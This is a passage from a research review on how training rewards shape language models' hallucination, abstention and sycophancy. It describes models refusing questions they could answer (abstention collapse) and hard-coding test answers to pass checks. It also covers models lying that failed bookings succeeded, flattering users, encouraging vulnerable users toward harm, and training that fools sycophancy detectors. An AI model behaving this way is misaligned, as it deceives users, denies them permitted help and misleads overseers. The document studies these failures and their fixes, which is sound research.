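A comparison run suggests that whether reinforcement learning reduces refusals depends on what it rewards. Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the models a point for refusing them. Three of the four models then refused between 70 and 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions, including those outside mathematics. The smallest model hardly changed on the mathematics sets.

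The size of the original loss is harder to interpret. The models seldom refused even before training, with average rates of up to about 20 per cent, so their refusal rates could not fall far. The test also counted a response as a refusal only if the final answer contained the exact words "I don't know". A model that noted the missing information and then answered under a stated assumption would have failed, although a teacher might accept that response to a badly printed exam question.

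OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, but comparing the model before and after can't identify which stage was responsible. Yao and colleagues later studied a related change in confidence by following open models through each stage. They measured firmness, which is how far a model's preferred answer leads the alternatives. Post-training made this lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points.

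Their results do not single out correctness rewards as the cause. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 both end their training with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Tülu 3's lead grew during fine-tuning and preference training but not in that last stage, whereas OLMo 2's grew in every stage. Greater firmness also doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, since a model that has become more accurate should be more confident. In Tülu 3, at least, most of the extra confidence came from training on example answers and preferences.

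### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than commercial chatbots. Yao and colleagues repeated their single-turn tests on Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. A user's claim still shifted the model's preferences and post-training still made its answers firmer, so those results probably do not depend on the models being small. The tests of objections covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

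The correction to Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that ability and information can matter more than size. A model that can find the right answer can earn approval honestly, so some misleading behaviour should decline as models improve. But people also give better models harder tasks, and a long program is no easier to check in ten minutes when a more capable model wrote it. Results from small models are therefore most likely to apply to larger models where the scorer is at a similar disadvantage.

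Shi and colleagues link their findings to OpenAI's reports of higher hallucination rates in reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but those models differ from their predecessors in many other ways. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini is also a reasoning model, and it abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, so large-scale reasoning training evidently doesn't have to destroy abstention. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI preserved abstention by rewarding it.

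Artificial prompts limit the sycophancy results more than the abstention results. A sentence such as "I think the answer is B" makes agreement easy to count, but few people talk to a chatbot that way and ask for a single letter in reply. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised the field for not checking whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A model could give up a correct multiple-choice answer because it treats the user's opinion as evidence, which most people wouldn't call flattery.

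Claude 2 remains the most relevant case for sycophancy because Anthropic measured a commercial model during its training and asked it to comment on arguments and poems as well as give short answers. Two of the three forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, though both were already present when it began. This is good evidence that optimising a commercial reward can make sycophancy worse, but it comes from a single training run in 2023, and the reward also favoured truthfulness.

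## Training experiments that change the reward

If accuracy scoring teaches models to guess, a reward that favours abstaining when unsure should make them guess less. Researchers have tested reward changes more thoroughly for hallucination than for sycophancy, probably because a program can check a date against a reference answer but can't easily tell tact from flattery.

### Rewards that take uncertainty into account

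In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it scores better than abstaining only when p is above 50 per cent.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence c, between 0 and 1, with every answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

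correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when c equals p. Substituting c = p gives an average of p − p(1 − p), or p², so a model that states its confidence honestly still earns more by finding better answers. Some other scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, a calibrated answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

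A developer can also train with the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, by stating the correctness threshold t in the prompt and varying it during training. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so an answer with probability p of being correct earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average.

The table compares these rewards for a model that is 40 per cent sure of one answer and 80 per cent sure of another.

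| Reward | Average for answering at 40% | Average for answering at 80% | What earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.40 | 0.80 | Answering both |
| TruthRL | −0.20 | 0.60 | Abstaining at 40%, answering at 80% |
| RLCR, stating the true confidence | 0.16 | 0.64 | Answering both and stating 40% and 80% |
| RLCR, claiming certainty | −0.20 | 0.60 | Never the best choice |
| Stated threshold of 30% | 0.14 | 0.71 | Answering both |
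| Stated threshold of 90% | −5.00 | −1.00 | Abstaining on both |

RLCR never favours abstaining. A model trained with it still gives an answer to which it assigns 40 per cent confidence, and states that low figure to warn the user against relying on the answer. Strictly speaking, the answer is no longer a hallucination, but it will mislead a reader who ignores the figure as often as it would without one. To prevent this, the developer can hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a cutoff.

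### Charging for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that subtracts one point for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the four sets.

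| Model | Binary reward: right | Binary reward: wrong | Three-level reward: right | Three-level reward: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama, without documents | 36.7% | 63.3% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% | 50.1% | 37.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen, without documents | 28.6% | 70.6% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

This is close to an ideal test of the incentive argument because only the reward for abstaining differs. Wrong answers fell by 29 to 58 percentage points, and right answers fell by 6 to 10. For Llama with documents, about four in five of the extra abstentions replaced a wrong answer. Abstaining at random would have replaced wrong answers less than half the time, so the model had learned something about which answers to withhold.

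Training with the new reward also cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG with documents from 43.5 per cent, the untrained model's rate, to 19.4 per cent, and raised its right answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. But training with the binary reward produced 60.3 per cent right answers, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would still pick the binary-reward model, even though it guesses.

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward for abstaining. Raising it from zero to half a point moves the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent, so the answers the model newly withheld should have been right between 50 and 75 per cent of the time, and the published figures imply that about 63 per cent were. Lowering the reward to minus half a point should have added answers that were right 25 to 50 per cent of the time, but only about 13 per cent were. The model responded in the right direction to both changes but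 did not follow the formula exactly.

### Scoring stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then measured calibration error, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is a perfect match.

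| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on accuracy alone worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions. RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, though the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on those questions.

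The classifier is a second model that learns to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It is a patch because it does not change the first model's reward, yet it achieved most of the improvement. Its drawback is that training and running two large models is expensive. This experiment therefore gives only modest support to the view that developers must change the objective to improve calibration.

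### Training one model for many thresholds

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests deducting one point for an error in homework help and 100 for an error in medical diagnosis, but it sets the penalty before training, so each penalty needs its own model. One model could serve both uses if the prompt stated a threshold instead.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and failed. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They got much better results by basing the reward on the model's stated confidence, using one formula equivalent to RLCR's. On hard mathematics problems, withholding low-confidence answers improved the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by more than it improved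 GPT-5's (0.806 against 0.207 on a logarithmic scale). Each gain is measured against the model's own ratio when it answers everything, so the result doesn't mean the small model was better at mathematics.

A year later, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each batch of attempts at a question, GRPO subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts abstain and half are wrong. The rewards are 0 and −1 if the penalty is one point, or 0 and −9 if it is nine points, and GRPO converts both pairs to +1 and −1. The penalty's size affects the converted rewards only in batches that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such batches were rare.

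He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. A few batches could then dominate training, because the penalty reaches nine points at a threshold of 90 per cent and grows without limit above it. To prevent this, they gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds by the same factor, which leaves the best decision unchanged. Their four-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent and on 49 per cent at a threshold of 90 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent.

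When a user asks for 90 per cent accuracy, the model is still overconfident and delivers 81. Most of this overconfidence concerns obscure facts. He and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, which closely followed the thresholds on school mathematics and general exam questions. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points. This implies that about 9 per cent of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with 8 per cent when it had to answer everything. It gave far fewer wrong answers than a model trained on accuracy alone, but mostly by answering less often rather than by picking out the answers it knew.

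That 30-billion-parameter model is the largest in these experiments, and it uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token, so no experiment here tests these rewards at the scale of a leading commercial chatbot.

### Models that stop answering

Error penalties can make a model refuse questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model got right 94 to 97 per cent of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would attempt one fell from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. When the hard questions contributed no reward, this median stayed at 100 per cent.

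Training on the hard questions had given the model a general habit of abstaining. Once a model almost never answers, training has almost no answers to reward, so the habit persists even where answering would earn points. The usual penalty for drifting from the base policy doesn't reverse this, because its effect on the choice between answering and abstaining fades as fast as the reward's. The average reward rises towards zero, which a developer could mistake for progress. A seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

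This experiment shows only that such a collapse can happen, since Che and colleagues built the mixture to trigger it and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word. They suggest that TruthRL avoided it partly because, on its training data, answering every question may not have scored worse than always refusing. *KARL* (2026) nevertheless reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models TruthRL used, fell into a similar "abstention trap" when trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Early in training, many batches contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those batches abstaining always scored above average.

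A milder version of this problem appears in search agents, models that look for information before answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports the effects of mixing unanswerable questions into their training.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Questions answered correctly | Questions refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 51.0% |
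| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

The increase from 20 to 30 per cent did little except make the model refuse more questions. Refusals rose by 23 points and correct answers fell by 12, so the model would have answered about half of the newly refused questions correctly. *CalibraRL* (2026) likewise found that a model said "I don't know" to some questions that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

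Fine-tuning on examples can make a model even more likely to decline questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the resulting Llama model abstained 91 per cent of the time and got 2 per cent right, down from 83 per cent before training. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 3 per cent of the same problems and got 85 per cent right.

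Che and colleagues propose that developers make the model answer every question during training, reward both correctness and honest confidence, and apply a confidence cutoff only when people use the model. In their small model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47 per cent to about 80 per cent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. The reward resembles RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight. The extra weight matters for questions the model almost always gets wrong, because RLCR's reward is p², where p is the chance of being right, and raising that chance from 1 to 2 per cent adds only 0.0003 points.

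### A penalty for agreeing

For sycophancy, the corresponding change is to subtract reward when the model endorses a user's false view. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. Recall that before any penalty, agreeing responses have a total weight of p × m₁ after training and correcting responses have (1 − p) × m₀, where p is now the base rate of agreement and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) in the two groups. Subtracting a penalty λ from every agreeing response multiplies the first weight by e^(−βλ). The agreement rate returns to p exactly when

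m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀

Taking logarithms gives λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, the developer needs no penalty.

In the earlier example, one extra unit of reward for agreeing, at a pressure of 1, raised agreement from 30 to 54 per cent. In that case m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 1. With that penalty, the agreeing responses have a weight of 0.3 and the correcting ones 0.7, so agreement returns to 30 per cent.

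Shapira and colleagues also prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, this penalty produces the one closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of any two agreeing responses, or of any two corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about writing well.

A developer would probably want a larger penalty, since 30 per cent agreement with false views is still a lot. In the example, the minimal penalty only makes agreement and correction score the same. A penalty of 2 would make correction score higher and reduce agreement to about 14 per cent.

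The right penalty can also depend on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier counterexample, every correction earns 1, while one flattering response in a hundred earns 4 and the rest earn nothing. The formula gives a penalty of zero at a pressure of 1, but about 0.7 at a pressure of 2. A penalty tuned in a short trial run might therefore be too small for the full run.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, and they left measuring its benefit over cruder methods to future work. The closest experiment is in an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). It used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to detect signs of sycophancy inside a reward model. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. According to Shapira and colleagues,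 Papadatos and Freedman showed this with best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the chatbot itself.

### Detectors that training can fool

That difference matters because selection can only choose among responses the model already gives, while reinforcement learning can gradually shift the model towards responses that please the user but that the probe misses. A model might stop writing "you're right" and instead support the user's view by mentioning only the facts that favour it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector is noisy, that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that optimising against a detector risks exploiting its systematic errors. They don't measure how quickly this would happen. Removing an agreement direction in public reward models also gave uneven results, which is another reason for caution.

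The detector must also determine whether the user is wrong, since the formula applies the penalty only to false views. Suppose a developer applied it to every view, and the reward otherwise treated agreement and disagreement equally. If a model had agreed with correct users 90 per cent of the time, a penalty of 1 at a pressure of 1 would cut that to about 77 per cent, and the model would contradict correct users more than twice as often.

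Rewarding a model for finding faults can have this effect even when false reports of faults earn nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained two small coding models to judge whether programs were correct. "Correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. No such input exists for a correct program, so calling one buggy earned nothing. Yet when the average reward for calling a faulty program buggy was three times the reward for "correct", the two models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of the correct programs. When it was twice as large, they did about as well as before training.

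According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the false accusations arose because updates on faulty programs also changed how the models judged sound ones. The experiment had no users, so it is only an analogy for sycophancy. Still, it suggests that a developer who gives a model a large reward for correcting users should also test it on users who are right.

### Replacing the raters

Developers can also use a model instead of people to make the comparisons that train the reward model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses using written principles. Shapira and colleagues favour this approach but don't test whether it reduces sycophancy.

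A model acting as judge may have its own bias toward agreement, like the biases in the reward fitted to Gemma's judgments and the supportiveness rubric that Claude Opus wrote. These examples don't show that AI judges are worse than people, and developers can at least correct a written rubric once they notice a problem. But replacing human raters with a model changes the objective only if the model scores corrections above flattery, and developers have to measure whether it does. As a safeguard, they could remove the user's opinion from the prompt before the judge sees it, although the response will often reveal that opinion.

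Judges can also undermine the rewards for abstaining. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by programs, because a language model may give credit for hedged text. Suppose a model is 40 per cent sure of an answer and hedges it. Under TruthRL's reward, where abstaining scores 0, the hedged answer scores −0.2 on average with a strict grader. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of the wrong hedged answers as right, the average rises to +0.16. Hedged guessing scores higher than abstaining once the judge accepts more than about one in six of the wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had three different language models grade TruthRL's answers on CRAG, and the rate of wrong answers was between 18 and 20 per cent each time. This makes it less likely that the improvement depended on one lenient judge, though all three could be too lenient towards hedged answers.

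### How much of the failure remains

None of these experiments eliminates hallucination on open factual questions. On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5 per cent of the time and gave a wrong answer the other 15.5 per cent. Some models trained only for accuracy were wrong on nearly all of them. Changing the reward therefore removed most of the errors on these questions. The rest probably come from incomplete training and confident false beliefs. More training with a three-level reward should discourage guessing, but it can't teach a model to doubt an answer when nothing in its activations distinguishes that answer from a correct one.

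The failure is rarest when a program can check everything the model claims. Bottman and Oblomkov also used logic puzzles in which the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. When they rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof or an equivalent certificate, the model gave the honest verdict on 90 to 99.5 per cent of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. Few questions people ask a chatbot come with such certificates.

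The researchers then rewarded the claim "it follows" even without a proof, which allowed the model to bluff. An honest "it doesn't follow" earned about 1.4 times as much as a bluff, but only if the model backed it up, which it did 66 per cent of the time. Honesty therefore earned about 8 per cent less on average, and models trained this way from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest, with at most a partial recovery. When the researchers first trained the same model with the stricter reward, its success rate rose to 77 per cent, so honesty earned about 7 per cent more than bluffing. After they switched to the reward that had produced bluffing, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs. The same reward can thus favour a failure in a weaker model and the wanted behaviour in a stronger one, so a developer may be able to remove a rewarded failure by improving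 the model first.

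## Tests of fixes that leave the reward unchanged

A developer can try to remove a failure without changing the reward, by changing the prompt, checking the model's answers, editing the finished model or altering the training data. If the persistence claim is right, such patches will wear off if training continues on the old reward. Few experiments have tested this, so for most patches the evidence shows only how well they work when first applied.

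### Instructions and rewording

A developer can add an instruction to the system prompt in minutes, and OpenAI did so as an emergency measure against the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain instruction with turning the user's claim into a question before the model answers.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They reworded each as a statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two models graded each reply from 0 to 15 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, while replies to the reworded versions scored higher,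 and their scores rose with the user's certainty.

In the one-step version of the fix, the model restates the claim as a question and then answers it. In the two-step version, one model rewrites the claim as a question and another answers it without seeing the original. For comparison, a third prompt told the model to respond "without being sycophantic". The published coefficients imply that this instruction cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy by about 46 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the one-step rewording and 81 per cent for the two-step rewording. Changing "I" to "the user" reduced the odds much less.

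Rewording removes the user's view, so it avoids the situation in which agreement earns a reward, but it doesn't make the model more able to resist agreeing. The results may also slightly overstate the benefit, because a reply to a bare question has no stated opinion to agree with. None of the 40 questions had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether rewording helps a model correct a false belief. It also covered only single messages, and an objection in the middle of a long conversation is harder to turn into a neutral question. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewording could make replies less empathetic or subtly change the user's meaning, which matters in medical conversations, but they didn't measure either effect.

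*SWAY* (2026) also found that a plain instruction not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy only moderately and sometimes backfired, while prompting models to consider the opposite premise brought it close to zero. The plain instruction included the sentence "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." A model that followed this literally would ignore the user's premise even when it was true.

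Neither experiment trained the models further. The closest test of that is by Shi and colleagues, who found that an instruction to say "I don't know" had a small effect, and that training on correctness then removed most of it. A separate rewriting model is better protected, because training the answering model can't change it. But the rewriter turns "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" into "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", so "yes" is always the answer that agrees with the user. If the developer kept rewarding the answering model for pleasing users who had made such claims, it could learn to say "yes".

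### Looking things up and answering twice

Retrieval, which puts relevant documents in the prompt, reduces hallucination by giving the model facts it lacks. But when the documents don't help, accuracy scoring still favours guessing. In the TruthRL experiments, adding documents reduced the Llama model's wrong answers by much less than changing the reward did.

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check in which a model abstains if it judges its own two answers inconsistent. The check made models abstain more when run on four leading models with the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores, which are rounded, so they may be off by a percentage point.

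| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check withheld about two to four wrong answers for each right one. With the check, 75 per cent of the answers GPT-5 gave were right, up from 53 per cent. But accuracy across all questions fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, so scoring models on accuracy discourages using the check. If each wrong answer loses one point, every model scores higher with the check, and Grok 4's score rises from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

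Grok 4 improved about as much, to 0.22, when the researchers skipped the check and only stated the scoring rule in the prompt. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with the rule alone and to 0.30 with the rule and the check. So stating the rule in the prompt can produce some of the caution that an error penalty in training is meant to produce, but not enough when the penalty is large. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. A program that always abstained would have scored higher.

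A prompt can also make a model abstain less. In a new run on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 per cent of questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the prompt said that only right answers counted and asked for a best guess, the model abstained on 1.5 per cent. Right answers rose from 16 to 22 per cent and wrong answers from 21 to 77 per cent, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

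Kalai and colleagues report that when the rule is stated, the check improves scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different procedure: the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, which raised accuracy by one or two points. The result supports stating the rule, but it doesn't show that abstaining can improve scores when errors aren't penalized.

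The check catches guesses that vary between attempts, like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, but misses errors that the model repeats. Further training on accuracy could therefore weaken it. Suppose a model gives one answer 40 per cent of the time, and that answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right. The model gives each of six other answers 10 per cent of the time. Two attempts then match only 22 per cent of the time, so the check usually makes the model abstain. But a model scores highest on accuracy by always giving the most likely answer. A model trained to do that would always pass the check but be wrong 60 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues didn't retrain the models, but Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training greatly widens the lead of a model's preferred answer suggests that the risk is real.

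### Editing a finished model

Researchers have also tried to correct models after training. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google made models less sycophantic by fine-tuning them on synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues describe such work as largely empirical, unlike their own method, which subtracts reward for agreement. Their formula predicts that a model corrected after training will regain some of its sycophancy if training resumes on the old reward.

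Activation steering changes the model's activations instead of its weights. Researchers find a direction by averaging the difference between the activations for agreeing and disagreeing replies, then subtract some of it while the model is writing. Removing such a direction gave uneven results in reward models, and it may do the same in a chatbot if the chatbot's activations have no single direction for agreement.

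A model that gives in less often to bad objections may also give in less often to good ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods for reducing sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. For example, if a user points out that the model has added the sales tax twice, the model should recalculate. A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test that includes only mistaken users, so testers should pair each bad objection with a good one.

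Later training for another purpose can also undo an edit. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer could therefore undo an earlier correction by adjusting a chatbot's tone, even if the new training didn't reward agreement.

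### Patches applied while the reward keeps running

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried to contain a failure while training kept rewarding it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave acceptably in nearly all of their test conversations. Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then collected new conversations, and stopped when the ratings levelled off.

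It was easy to please the users with harmful responses. Some wanted encouragement to gamble, drink or steal. Others asked the model to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and these users couldn't see the error message. A third group was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and tended to give good ratings later in the conversation if they tried it. The rest asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

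Within a few rounds, the model learned to please all of these users. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling her employer's medication to pay for more. The model called the plan clever and told her how to hide it. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

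Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the conversations about harmful habits with a mixed population. Each user had a short profile. Only susceptible users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

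The model could use almost any cue to tell the two groups apart. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent with other users.

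The mixed population is good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, because the same model, in the same training run, gave good advice to the people who rewarded it. An average reward gap can also mislead. With 2 per cent of users favouring the harmful reply and 98 per cent favouring the good one, the average over all users would very probably favour good advice, so a developer who checked only that average would expect no problem.

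The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and the other PKU SafeRLHF. In the conversations about harmful habits, this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data was as much as 75 per cent of the training material. Corrective examples were therefore a weak defence while training still rewarded the opposite behaviour. The safety data did improve the model's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the patch had worked. But the tests had barely detected the problem even before the patch, when the harmful models often scored about the same as the original.

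The second patch used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model trained on them. The researchers tried three versions of the filter, using a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, they led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead try to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

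In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the model still became harmful. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the borderline conversations that remained. Among the replies that passed the filter, users' ratings favoured the more indulgent ones, so each round could make the model a little more indulgent. The filter also discards conversations without penalising the model for them, while an honest reply that displeased the user could still count as a thumbs-down.

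In another version, the researchers added the discarded conversations to the thumbs-down examples. This changes the training objective wherever the judge detects the harm, because the harmful reply then scores below an acceptable one. This version didn't clearly outperform the other filters, so the experiment is evidence against relying on an imperfect judge as well as against patches. The judge was weakest where the harm was subtle.

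All the users were simulated, and some of the settings were contrived, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, such as those where booking tools always failed or harmful choices reliably led to good ratings. We can't tell from the results how often a commercial chatbot would learn such behaviour. They do show that a small group of users can be enough for a model to learn it, if the model has some way to recognise them.

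### Asking for the failure during training

Inoculation prompting also keeps the flawed training signal, but changes the prompts paired with it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. They fine-tuned the model on the same flawed responses, then tested it without the request.

This probably works because a model learns less from an example it would already have produced. If we treat flattering or not flattering as a single choice, each flattering training example pushes up the log-odds of flattery under the next-word objective by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to not flattering. If the model would have flattered 10 per cent of the time, the push is proportional to 0.9. If an instruction to flatter has already raised that figure to 90 per cent, the push is proportional to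 0.1, a ninth as strong.

Wichers and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passed only that test, the model cheated less on ordinary requests and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training. The researchers think it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from the cheating solutions. In another experiment, they trained a Qwen model on persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. With four of the five instructions they tried during training, it was less abusive than when they added only a safety instruction at test time.

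Across the settings, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The Qwen programming model was an exception, because the instructions worked even though none of them made it cheat before training. Weaker training pressure to cheat can't explain that result, so the model may also have learned during training to associate cheating with the instruction.

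In the sycophancy experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2B on problems about greatest common divisors. In the training examples, a user proposed a solution, and the model praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. After this training, the model also confirmed wrong solutions. Most instructions telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this behavior, both on these problems and on other tasks, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the original task. For comparison, the researchers left the training unchanged and warned the model at test time that the user might be wrong. The best of seven such warnings had only a minor effect.

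But the users in the training data were always right, so training rewarded agreement only with correct solutions. By the definitions used here, the sycophancy was an unprevented failure that generalized from the examples, not a rewarded one. The programming and Reddit experiments are better tests of the persistence claim because their training examples contained the failure itself.

The method is also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement with wrong solutions. Adding the instructions to data without the unwanted behaviour did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks themselves, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

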